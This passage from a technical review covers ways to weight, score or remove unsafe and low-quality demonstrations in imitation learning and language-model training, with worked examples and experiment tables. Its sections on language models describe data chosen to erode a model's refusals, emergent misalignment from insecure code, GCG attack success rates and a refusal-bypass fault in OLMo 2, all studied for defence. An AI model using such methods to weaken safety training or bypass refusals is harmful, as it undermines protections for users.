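| Clone of pooled data | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 | 83.6 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 | 84.8 |
| Importance-weighted cloning | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 | 85.2 |

With the training histories, weighting hardly improved on simple pooling. When some of the actions were wrong, importance weighting roughly doubled the pooled clone's score on the running tasks. The pooled clone averaged 35% on those tasks, but whether it beat a clone of the single expert trajectory depended on the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the pooled clone scored 558 and the expert-only clone scored 2,468. On HalfCheetah, the pooled clone scored 5,561 and the expert-only clone scored 931.

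### Weighting by reward

Where the data includes rewards, weights can come from outcomes instead of resemblance. Advantage-weighted regression starts from the advantage A(s, a), which is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action a in state s instead of following its current policy. It then clones every recorded action with a weight that grows exponentially with the advantage:

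L(π) = − Σ exp(A(s, a) / β) log π(a | s)

The temperature β controls how sharply the weights differ. With β = 1, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 2.7 and an advantage of −3 gives 0.05.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, apply this idea to whole trajectories. They rescale returns to run from 0 to 1 and weight each trajectory in proportion to exp(G/β), where G is its return. A second version first subtracts the average return expected from the trajectory's starting state, so that a lucky start does not raise the weight. Their theory assumes that the environment is random only in its starting state, because otherwise a high return may reflect luck. However, the weights also helped in control tasks with random dynamics.

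Hong and colleagues mixed small amounts of good data into random data for four running tasks. When 5 to 10% of the data was good, learners using the weights matched the same learners trained ordinarily on a full expert dataset. Keeping only the top 10% of trajectories was less reliable. It did not improve on ordinary training when 1% of the data was good, and about nine in ten of the trajectories it kept would then have been random. On 30 standard datasets with more good trajectories, the weights made little difference to the offline reinforcement learning methods but substantially improved behaviour cloning, making it competitive with them. However, like filtering by return, these weights favour unsafe trajectories that earn high returns, such as those of a driver who arrives early by running red lights.

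### How extreme weights shrink a dataset

Large differences in weight mean that a few examples determine most of what the policy learns. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

A weighted average of independent values with the same variance is as precise as a plain average of n_eff of them. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of examples. In the first junction example, with 950 weights of 1.05 and 50 of 0.001, n_eff is 950, the same as if the unsafe trips had been deleted.

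Suppose that 990 trajectories have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 100. Σw is 1,099 and Σw² is about 100,010, so n_eff is only 12. Clipping the weights at 2 raises n_eff to 284, but it also cuts the ten trajectories' share of the total weight from 91% to 17%. This makes the estimate more stable but moves the policy back towards the mixed data. Choosing the temperature β involves the same compromise. At β = 0.1, Hong and colleagues' formula gives the best trajectory about 22,000 times the weight of the worst. Their error bound contains Σw², which equals 1/n_eff when the weights sum to 1.

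A small clean set also makes the weights unreliable, though the formula treats them as known. Yoon and Seo say that severe imbalance between the two sets biases the classifier's boundary, and that ratios estimated from few expert examples vary widely. They add a penalty that pulls the classifier towards a separate estimate of the ratio, computed from one model of each dataset's actions and another of its states. With this penalty, the classifier converged faster and more steadily in tests with a million extra samples and varying amounts of expert data.

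### Tests with deliberate contamination

Pandian and Baheri tested their method by corrupting between 20 and 100% of the trajectories in four simulated running tasks. They added heavy noise to the actions, added slight noise to the states, shuffled the recorded next states, or reversed the sign of positive rewards. The clean reference set was 20% of the expert trajectories, much more than the single trajectory in Li and colleagues' running tasks. At up to 60% contamination, the weighted clone kept over 80% of the return it earned with clean data. An ordinary clone lost roughly 0.8 percentage points of its return for every point of contamination. With slight state noise, weighting lowered the return by 3 to 7% on two of the robots.

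Several of these results are hard to explain. Pandian and Baheri report that an ordinary clone lost 40 to 50% of its return when they shuffled the recorded next states in every trajectory, but such a clone learns only from states and actions, so the shuffling should not affect it. When they added noise to the actions of every trajectory, there were no clean trajectories for the weights to favour, a case the theory does not cover. The weighted clone still earned over 10,000 on HalfCheetah. That score would be surprising even with clean data, because the dataset is of the "medium" kind, which Hong and colleagues describe as coming from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and Li and colleagues' expert earned 11,115 on this task. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

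The test is also easier than finding unsafe driving, because heavy noise alters every action in a trajectory, while a driver who runs one red light may drive normally for the rest of the trip.

### Resemblance is not safety

The main objection to these weights is that they measure how ordinary an example is among good data, which is an unreliable guide to whether it is safe. The driver who hit ice and steered out of the skid did everything right, but if none of the 50 vetted drivers met any ice, the classifier will probably give that trip a low score. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes the same criticism, that weights based on the expert's distribution waste good demonstrations outside it, whereas weights based on advantage would keep them.

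Recording more vetted drivers helps only if some of them skid. If experts never enter a dangerous state, the true density ratio for a recovery from it is zero, so even a perfect classifier would discard the recovery. Researchers could record experts deliberately entering dangerous states and recovering, but Yoon and Seo note that covering a wide range of such situations is expensive.

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, address this with a method called ILID, which selects actions by where they lead. It first trains a classifier on states alone, to recognise those that resemble the expert's. Whenever an imperfect trajectory reaches such a state, ILID keeps the preceding 20 steps, however much they differ from the expert's. The driver's actions on the ice stay in the data because they returned the car to ordinary driving.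 ILID then clones the selected steps only in states unfamiliar to the expert, because without that restriction the selected actions interfered with the expert's and training became unstable. It combines this cloning with importance-weighted cloning on the pooled data.

Yue and colleagues compared ILID with the other methods using 1 to 25 expert trajectories, depending on the task, and 1,000 imperfect ones. It scored highest on 20 of 21 tasks. In this selection, 0 is a random policy and 100 the expert:

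| Task | DWBC | Importance-weighted cloning | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, running | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Hopper, running | 78.3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 22.0 | 9.9 | 72.3 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
| Robot hand, hammering | 14.6 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| Robot arm, lifting (from images) | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

The gains are especially large in the mazes, where a robot that strays from the expert's path must find its way back. ILID still needs imperfect data that includes some of the expert's states, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not include any in tasks where only the expert can reach those states.

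ILID also does not check what happens before a trajectory returns to states in the expert data. Suppose a driver mounts the pavement to pass a queue and rejoins the road a few seconds later. The expert data doesn't include driving on the pavement, but the driver returns to ordinary traffic, so ILID could select those steps for the same reason it selects the recovery from the skid.

The classifier can also make the opposite error and give a high score to an unsafe act in familiar surroundings. If a driver runs one red light in a trip of 500 steps, the other 499 may look just like a vetted driver's, so a classifier that scores the whole trip may well score it highly. Scoring single steps helps, but the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it are still familiar, and the only sign of danger is that the driver did not brake. That sign would be enough if both distributions were known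 perfectly, because vetted drivers never run red lights and the density ratio would be zero. But a classifier trained on 50 trips has to estimate that ratio from however many red lights those trips happened to include.

The experiments described here cannot show how often this happens, because they score policies by return or accuracy and do not count safety violations. A policy that ran one red light and lost no reward would score as well as one that stopped. An alternative that does not depend on resemblance is to estimate how much each example changes the trained policy's behaviour, and weight or remove it accordingly.

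## Scoring what each demonstration contributes

An example can make a model worse even if a reviewer would see no reason to delete it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson took a language model that refused harmful requests and trained it further on 100 ordinary examples, many of them lists or maths questions. They had picked these examples because training on them would push the model in the same direction as training on harmful answers. Attacks on the model then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

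A contribution score estimates how much one demonstration raises or lowers a chosen measure of the trained model's behaviour, such as its success rate, its average cost or the probability of a harmful answer. A demonstration of recovering from a skid can score well even if no vetted driver ever skidded, as long as the measure covers driving on icy roads.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the chosen measure for a model trained on the set of examples S, with higher values being better. The leave-one-out score of example i compares the full dataset D with the same dataset minus that example:

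LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D without i)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the examples to an empty dataset one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. The Shapley value of i is the average change when i arrives:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(earlier examples and i) − v(earlier examples)]

Under either definition, a negative score means that the example makes the model worse.

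The two scores differ most when examples are redundant. Suppose a log contains two copies, A and B, of an episode in which a driver runs a red light at one junction, and either copy is enough to make the policy do the same. Let v be −1 if the policy runs that light and 0 if it stops. Deleting A changes nothing because B remains, so A's leave-one-out score is LOO(A) = −1 − (−1) = 0. Likewise, LOO(B) = 0. Someone who deletes only examples with negative leave-one-out scores will therefore keep both copies, and the policy will still run the light.

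In half of all orders, A arrives before B and lowers v from 0 to −1. In the other half, B has already lowered v, so A adds nothing. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of −½, and together these account for the total damage of −1. With ten copies, each would get −0.1. The operator still has to delete every copy to remove the fault, but can now identify them from their scores.

Applying either definition directly takes a lot of computation. Leave-one-out on a log of 1,000 trips takes 1,001 training runs. An exact Shapley calculation requires training a model on each of the 2^1,000 possible subsets, so researchers average over a sample of orderings of the trips instead.

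### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out score without retraining. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ). At the minimum, θ*, the gradient ∇L is zero.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). At the new minimum θ_ε, the gradient of this sum must be zero:

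∇L(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0

Because ε is tiny, θ_ε lies close to θ*, and the first term is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Substituting this and solving for the movement gives

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Any measure f of the model's behaviour changes by its own gradient multiplied by this movement. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

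influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) measures how the loss on z changes with the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a parameter change, which is small in directions where the loss on the rest of the data curves steeply. The gradient ∇f converts the parameter change into a change in the behaviour that f measures. Deleting z changes its weight by −1/n, so f changes by about −1/n times the influence.

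The influence calculation can be checked by hand for the junction where 50 of 1,000 drivers ran the light. The clone has one parameter, its probability p of running the light, and training sets p to 0.05. At that value, the Hessian is 1/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21. The loss on an unsafe trip is −log p, and its gradient is −1/p, or −20. If f is simply p, then ∇f is 1 and the influence of an unsafe trip is 20/21, or about 0.95. Deleting one unsafe trip should therefore lower p by 0.95/1,000, or 0.00095. Retraining on the remaining 999 trips gives p = 49/999, which is also lower by 0.00095.

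The estimate is less accurate for groups of demonstrations. Adding up the predicted effects of deleting each of the 50 unsafe trips gives a p of 0.25%, when the true value is zero. The estimate also handles redundancy no better than leave-one-out, since it approximates the same quantity.

### CUPID: from single steps to success

A robot policy can predict the actions in held-out demonstrations well and still fail the task. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses J, the policy's expected return when it runs, as f instead of the natural choice, the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations. A rollout (an episode run by the trained policy) gets a return R of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.

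J depends on the physics of the task, which the learner does not know and cannot differentiate. A standard identity from reinforcement learning avoids the problem. The probability of a rollout τ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses, and only the action probabilities depend on the parameters. The gradient is therefore

∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′) ]

with the sum running over the steps (s′, a′) of the rollout. Inserting this into the influence formula breaks the effect of a demonstration into effects between pairs of steps. Agia and colleagues define the action influence of a training step (s, a) on a rollout step (s′, a′) as

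−∇log π(a′ | s′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

This is how much extra weight on the training step would raise the log-probability of the action the robot took in the rollout. The score of a whole demonstration ξ is then

score(ξ) = E[ (R(τ)/H_T) Σ Σ action influence ]

where H_T is the length of an episode and the sums run over every step of the rollout and every step of the demonstration. A demonstration scores badly if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely, and well if it did the same for successful ones.

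The operator trains a policy on all the data by behavior cloning, runs it, labels each rollout as a success or failure, and averages over the rollouts to score each demonstration. CUPID then deletes the lowest-scoring demonstrations from the training set, or picks the highest-scoring ones from a new batch. To keep the calculation manageable, it compresses the gradients with random projections and uses an approximate Hessian.

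### CUPID's filtering and selection experiments

Agia and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated tasks, with 300 human demonstrations each, and three tasks on a real robot arm, with 120 to 160 each. Every demonstration completed its task, so they cover low-quality data but not unsafe data. CUPID used 100 rollouts per simulated task and 25 per real one.

In simulation, DemInf, a competing method that selects diverse and predictable demonstrations, kept data with the highest human quality ratings. Policies trained on CUPID's lower-rated selections still matched or beat those trained on DemInf's. The best results came from a variant that combines CUPID's score with a measure of each demonstration's consistency. On Transport, a two-armed task, it used less than a third of the demonstrations and still beat the published result for the same type of policy.

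The benefit depended on the task. Deleting almost any demonstration made the policy worse on Square, while about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance on Lift, so most of the Lift data was redundant rather than harmful.

The real-robot tasks show more clearly why a demonstration's appearance can mislead. In one task, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and placed it. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy cloned from all the data failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after filtering or selection the policy succeeded 84 to 88% of the time. DemInf and the mixed score both rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as low quality, and their policies kept sliding the bin.

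In another task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared mostly with horizontal pulls, so the cloned policy pulled horizontally whenever it saw white and succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). CUPID deleted many of the white-background horizontal pulls and raised success to 21 of 25 trials (84%). On a rope-tying task, CUPID improved the base policy's success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection.

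### Quality over Quantity and ATHENA

CUPID needs rollouts from a trained policy. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small validation set of good demonstrations. It also drops the Hessian and scales every gradient to length 1, so a training step's score is how closely its gradient matches the direction of a validation step's gradient.

CUPID adds up a training step's influence over all the rollout steps. Lee and colleagues argue that most of these comparisons add noise, because a picking-up motion reveals little about how to turn a screw. They keep only the closest match:

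score(s, a) = max over validation steps of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

where g is the scaled gradient. They then average over each trajectory and keep the trajectories with the highest averages. When they selected single steps instead, the method kept choosing moments of grasping and neglected the approach to the object.

Lee and colleagues' simulated test used 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin, with 10 successful trajectories for validation. Their method produced policies that beat those from two methods that select data by similarity, by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. When they knew how many successes the data contained, they kept that many trajectories. An operator with an unlabelled log would not know that number.

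Scoring against a validation set also shares part of the weakness of scoring by resemblance. If the set contains no skids, it provides little basis for favouring a recovery from one. Another drawback is that taking the maximum gives a high score to a step that matches one validation step but conflicts with all the others.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps CUPID's rollouts but reduces the computation enough to handle models with billions of parameters. Each layer's gradient is the product of two much smaller pieces, the layer's input and the error passed back to it. ATHENA compresses these pieces before multiplying them, and approximates the full Hessian by keeping only its most important directions. Scoring 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks took 25.7 GPU-hours instead of about 8,055.

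When one policy learns many tasks, filtering by a single ranking can remove nearly all the data for some tasks. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, by its effect on its own task and by its effect on the others, and multiplies the two resulting scores. A demonstration 20% of the way down one ranking and 40% down the other scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

In simulation, deleting half the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 29.43% to 30.33%. Random deletion also helped somewhat, so this is weak evidence that the scores found harmful data. The real-robot results are stronger. Across six tasks, the policy trained on ATHENA's best two-thirds succeeded in 68.0% of trials, against 60.0% with all the data, 50.0% with a random two-thirds, and 47.3% with demonstrations selected by expert quality ratings. With 150 trials per method, the gain over the full dataset is 12 successes,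 but the gain over random deletion is 27.

### Scores depend on the learner

An example's contribution score depends on both the example and the algorithm that learns from it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, show this on a simple control problem: holding a two-dimensional system near zero without using too much force. They estimated the Shapley values of 50 trajectories and compared them with how much each trajectory revealed about the system, measured by how evenly it explored all directions of the states and actions.

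With REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the more informative trajectories had lower values (correlation −0.38). When Li and colleagues rescaled the states to vary equally in every direction, which steadies the learning updates, the correlation became +0.29. Their explanation is that uninformative trajectories produce noisy updates, which help REINFORCE escape from regions where learning stalls. Once the updates are steady, this advantage disappears and information matters more.

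The scores were also poor guides to deletion. The policy trained on all 50 trajectories had a return of about −16,000. Deleting a random 20% lowered the return to −37,000, while deleting the 20% with the lowest leave-one-out scores lowered it to −49,000, and deleting by Shapley value lowered it to −222,000. Li and colleagues attribute the Shapley result to averaging over datasets of every size, when deletion concerns only the full dataset. A trajectory that adds little to a small dataset may be needed in the full one. They estimated most of the values from a single learning step, which may have made the estimates less accurate.

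This result comes from one small problem and a reinforcement learning algorithm rather than behaviour cloning, and scores do sometimes transfer between models. Xu and colleagues computed scores on a robot model called π0 and used them to filter the training data for its successor, π0.5. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% raised π0.5's average success rate from 41% to 53%. Agia and colleagues found similar transfer from small policies to π0 on two tasks, and suggest that it works when the low-quality behaviour would harm any learner.

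### Gradient scores for language models

Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples and scored each one by how well its gradient aligned with those of the misaligned model's harmful answers. They report the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

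They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 examples for training assistants. They used a small model's gradients to score every example against 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, and deleted the 20% with the highest scores. Like Quality over Quantity, the method omits the Hessian. It also uses only the last four blocks of the network. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs.

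The table shows how often the GCG attack succeeded on models trained on each version of the data. GCG searches for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

| Model | All data | Random 20% deleted | 20% chosen by a language-model judge | 20% chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
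| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues' headline reduction of up to 22% is relative and comes from the fall of 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. A different attack leads the model towards the harmful request over several conversation turns. Filtering reduced its success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the filtered models remained far from safe.

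Capability hardly changed. On school maths problems, the Llama 8B model fell from 68.5% to 67.5%, and Olmo rose from 35.2% to 36.7%. The refusal rate for harmless requests stayed within four points of its original level on all four models. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37% to 46%, but random deletion raised it to 45%, so the choice of which examples to delete cannot explain the gain.

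On the 1B Llama model, attack success fell steadily as Reddy and colleagues deleted up to 20% of the data, but at 40% it was back to 39%, slightly above its starting level. This is likely because the filter also removes useful safety training data. Even at 20%, it deleted 39% of a subset built around attempts to get harmful answers, including at least one example in which the assistant plainly refused.

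### Tracing one fault in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault in OLMo 2, an open language model, that nobody had introduced deliberately. The model usually refused harmful requests, but it complied with 7.6% of them when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The fault appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Another language model had chosen the favoured answers, and it had sometimes picked a harmful answer over a refusal.

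The method compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of gradients. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the fault and averaged the difference in activations between a harmful answer and a harmless one to get a probe. For each of the 378,341 training pairs, they calculated the same difference between the favoured and rejected answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe. They changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. The table gives the rate of harmful answers afterwards.

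| Ranking method | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language-model toxicity ratings | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Deleting 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe cut harmful answers by 63%. Switching the labels on the same pairs, so that the model learned to favour the answers it had been taught to reject, cut harmful answers by 78%. But switching the labels on 30,000 random pairs cut them by 35%, so the probe's ranking accounts for only part of the 78% reduction. Deleting random pairs had little effect, so the 63% reduction is stronger evidence that the probe found data responsible for the harmful answers.

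Deletion barely changed maths and instruction-following scores. Switching lowered the maths score from 72.5% to 68.2%. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.8% to 9.2% with deletion and to 11.2% with switching.

The answers in the training pairs came from 20 language models, some of which supplied far more than their share of the highest-ranked pairs. Deleting all data from the four most over-represented models cut harmful answers by 85% when the ranking compared each pair with the 150 separate activation differences and kept the best match. With the ordinary probe, the reduction was about 69%.

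### Turning a score into a weight or a deletion

Contribution scores can determine how much weight each example gets in the training loss or which examples to delete. The influence formula describes the effect of a small change in weight, so it should predict modest down-weighting better than large deletions. At the junction, halving the weight of all 50 unsafe trips lowers p to 2.56%. The formula predicts 2.63%, a smaller error than it makes when the trips are deleted.

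None of the experiments above trained a model with fractional weights. Xu and colleagues tested deletion, Lee and colleagues tested selection, and Li and colleagues deleted or selected whole trajectories. Agia and colleagues tested deletion and the addition of new demonstrations, while Xiao and Aranguri tested deletion and label switching. Reddy and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples that promote safe behaviour, but they tested only deletion. The results show that the scores can identify useful deletions, but they do not show whether weights based on the scores would work better.

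### Cost, noise and unseen harms

Rollouts are now a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing, particularly for safety. Xiao and Aranguri ranked their whole dataset for about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for a language-model judge. But scoring the driving log with CUPID would require letting the clone drive and recording which trips ended badly. A good simulator would solve this, but many tasks don't have one. Language models are easier to test because a harmful answer in a laboratory hurts nobody.

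A more serious objection is that the rankings can be noisy. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a small number of harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data and checked whether different methods could find them. On Llama 2 7B, planted examples made up 0.1% of the ten highest-ranked examples for the classical influence function, 90.4% for LESS, a newer gradient method, and 99.6% for their own method, which uses internal representations and their gradients. For LESS, the share fell to 24% in the top 250. The test suits methods that compare meaning, because the planted examples resemble the harmful answers they cause. Insecure code is harder to find because it does not resemble the harmful answers it leads to.

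A noisy ranking can still be useful if it puts most harmful examples below most helpful ones. Agia and colleagues found that CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport, although the individual scores were less certain. The risk grows with the number of deletions. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, the gradient ranking worked well for 12,000 deletions but lost more than half of its benefit at 30,000. Scores for single examples also don't account for how examples interact, and this error matters more in large groups.

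Most of these methods can trace a harm only after someone has observed it. When Reddy and colleagues repeated their insecure-code test on the version of the Mistral model from before the harmful training, the AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.431, slightly worse than chance. The test could detect the connection between insecure code and harmful answers only after the model had become misaligned. Filtering Tulu 3 required thousands of examples of the kind of answer to prevent, though not a faulty model.

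Xiao and Aranguri offer a partial solution. They took a random sample of user prompts on which the model's answers had changed during training, compared it with a random sample of training pairs, and grouped those whose activation differences matched. They found the fault with harmless instructions this way, along with changes such as bolder headings and longer greetings. A person still had to read the groups and recognise the dangerous one, and the method would have missed any fault that none of the sampled prompts triggered.

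*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no examples of harm. Designed for models that generate new data as they train, it compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of its batch and discards the example if the two point in opposite directions. The method assumes that most of each batch is good. If 800 of 1,000 drivers ran the light and the policy was initially equally likely to stop or run it, the average gradient would push the policy towards running it, and the method would discard the examples from the 200 drivers who stopped.

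## The case for using unsafe trajectories as examples of what to avoid

Hospital records include deaths, which are some of the best evidence about which treatments to avoid. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi and colleagues used such records to study medical dead-ends, which they define as conditions from which an intensive-care patient will die whatever the treatment. Under their rule, a policy should choose a treatment less often the more likely it is to lead to a dead-end. In records of patients with sepsis, they found both dead-ends and treatments that this rule would have discouraged.

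Deleting the fatal episodes would discard this evidence. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 100 patients, of whom 30 died, and drug B to 100 equally ill patients, of whom 5 died. After deletion, the log contains 70 patients on A and 95 on B, all of whom survived. A policy cloned from that log still chooses A 42% of the time, and nothing in the remaining data suggests that A is more dangerous. Deletion works least well when a dangerous action usually turns out well, because most episodes containing it pass the filter.

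The alternative is to use the failures as examples of what to avoid. Such examples are often easy to obtain. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues) points out that companies already collect recordings from crashed cars and users' reports of toxic chatbot replies.

### Why reversing the loss fails

The obvious way to use an undesirable demonstration is to reverse the sign of the cloning loss, −log π(a | s), so that training makes the demonstrated actions less likely. But the reversed loss has no lower limit, so a few bad examples can come to dominate training. Reducing the probability of running a red light from 5% to 0.5% improves the loss by 2.3, and so does reducing it from 0.5% to 0.05%, even though the second change matters much less for safety.

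The same problem arises with whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, has no upper limit. Jang and colleagues therefore reject the simple approach of maximising the policy's KL divergence from the bad data.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad behaviour

SafeDICE needs a small set of undesirable trajectories and a large unlabelled log. Let d_U(s, a) be how often the log contains action a in state s, and let d_N and d_P be the same frequencies for bad and good behaviour. If a fraction α of the log is bad, then

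d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N

and solving for the good behaviour gives

d_P = (d_U − α d_N) / (1 − α)

The learner then imitates d_P, which requires minimising a divergence instead of maximising one. α is unknown, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no frequency negative, which is the smallest value of d_U/d_N over all states and actions. At the junction where 5% of drivers ran the light, the ratio for running it is 0.05/1 if every driver in the undesirable set did so. SafeDICE then sets α to 0.05, and the subtraction leaves only the drivers who stopped.

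In the hospital example, the 35 fatal episodes are 17.5% of the log. Subtracting them with α = 0.175 gives the same result as deleting them, with drug A chosen 42% of the time. But drug A accounts for 50% of the log and 86% of the deaths, so SafeDICE's rule sets α to 0.5/0.86, or about 0.58. This removes drug A entirely, so the policy always chooses drug B. Because α is overestimated, the method avoids the dangerous treatment instead of only recovering the good behaviour in the log.

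SafeDICE also requires the target distribution to be one that some policy could produce, meaning that how often the policy is in each state must match how often its actions lead there. As a result, an action that looks harmless gets less weight if it leads to states where bad behaviour is common. Finally, SafeDICE clones the unlabelled log with these weights.

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three tasks with limits on a robot's position or joint speeds, and two navigation tasks with hazards. The unlabelled log held 5,000 trajectories for Cartpole and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. Returns in the table are normalised.

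| Task | Undesirable trajectories | Clone of the log (return / cost) | SafeDICE (return / cost) | Average cost of safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 100 / 184 | 100 / 155 | 72 |
| Walker | 10 | 98 / 152 | 100 / 69 | 56 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 100 / 178 | 100 / 148 | 97 |
| Goal | 50 | 94 / 51 | 92 / 39 | 14 |
| Button | 50 | 89 / 98 | 71 / 71 | 12 |

On Walker, with ten undesirable trajectories, the share of episodes that broke the cost limit fell from 22% to zero, with no loss of return. SafeDICE also beat the other methods on this task when safe trajectories outnumbered unsafe ones in the log by four to one, and when the ratio was reversed. The navigation results are weaker. On Button, 30% of episodes still broke the limit, and the average cost was almost six times that of the safe demonstrations. Some loss of return was unavoidable there because the safe demonstrations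 earned much less than the unsafe ones.

Jang and colleagues also ran COptiDICE, giving it the true reward and cost of every step. It incurred lower costs than SafeDICE on Cartpole and Quadruped but higher costs on the other three tasks. A few labelled failures can therefore be as useful as much more detailed information, at least for some learners.

### ContraDICE: staying close to good data

A learner can safely maximise its distance from bad data if it also has good data to stay close to. ContraDICE, the method Hoang and colleagues propose, minimises

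KL(d ‖ d_G) − λ KL(d ‖ d_B)

where d is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, d_G and d_B are the same frequencies in the good and bad data, and λ sets how strongly the policy moves away from the bad data. Writing out both divergences gives

(1 − λ) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_G + λ Σ d log d_B

The last two sums are linear in d, and the first is convex (it curves upwards everywhere). The whole objective is therefore convex when λ is at most 1, so training cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the best one. When λ is greater than 1, the objective curves downwards instead.

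For a single decision, ignoring where each action leads, the minimum for λ below 1 is

d ∝ (d_G / d_B^λ)^(1/(1 − λ))

Suppose good drivers coming up behind a cyclist hold back 80% of the time, pass with a wide gap 16% of the time and pass closely 4% of the time. Bad drivers hold back equally often, but pass widely 4% of the time and closely 16%. With λ = 0.5, the formula becomes d_G²/d_B, and the policy holds back 55% of the time, passes widely 44% and passes closely 0.7%, compared with 4% for a clone of the good drivers.

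The policy also passes widely almost three times as often as the good drivers do. The formula favours whatever distinguishes good drivers from bad ones, whether or not it makes driving safer. At λ = 0.9, the policy would pass widely almost every time. Hoang and colleagues found that ContraDICE worked well over a broad range of λ, but the value noticeably affected the results, and they set it separately for each task. An operator who cannot run the policy would have difficulty choosing λ.

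ContraDICE was tested on 18 datasets covering simulated running, a robot hand and a kitchen robot. In the running tasks, the learner had one expert trajectory, ten undesirable ones, and an unlabelled set that mixed 30 more expert trajectories into a large amount of poor behaviour. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is roughly an expert, ContraDICE averaged 94.1 across all datasets with the undesirable trajectories and 78.8 without them. Adding them improved the score on every dataset, by 0.3 to 57.6 points.

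SafeDICE averaged only 19.5 in the same tests, but it had no labelled expert trajectory, so most of this gap is weak evidence of how well each method uses bad examples. The comparison between ContraDICE's two versions is more informative, although it concerns low-quality behaviour, because the undesirable trajectories came from unskilled policies. The main results include scores but no safety costs.

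### UNIQ: starting from the failures

Expert demonstrations are sometimes unavailable. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, use only undesirable trajectories and a large unlabelled set. UNIQ learns a reward function r and a policy π together, by minimising

E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

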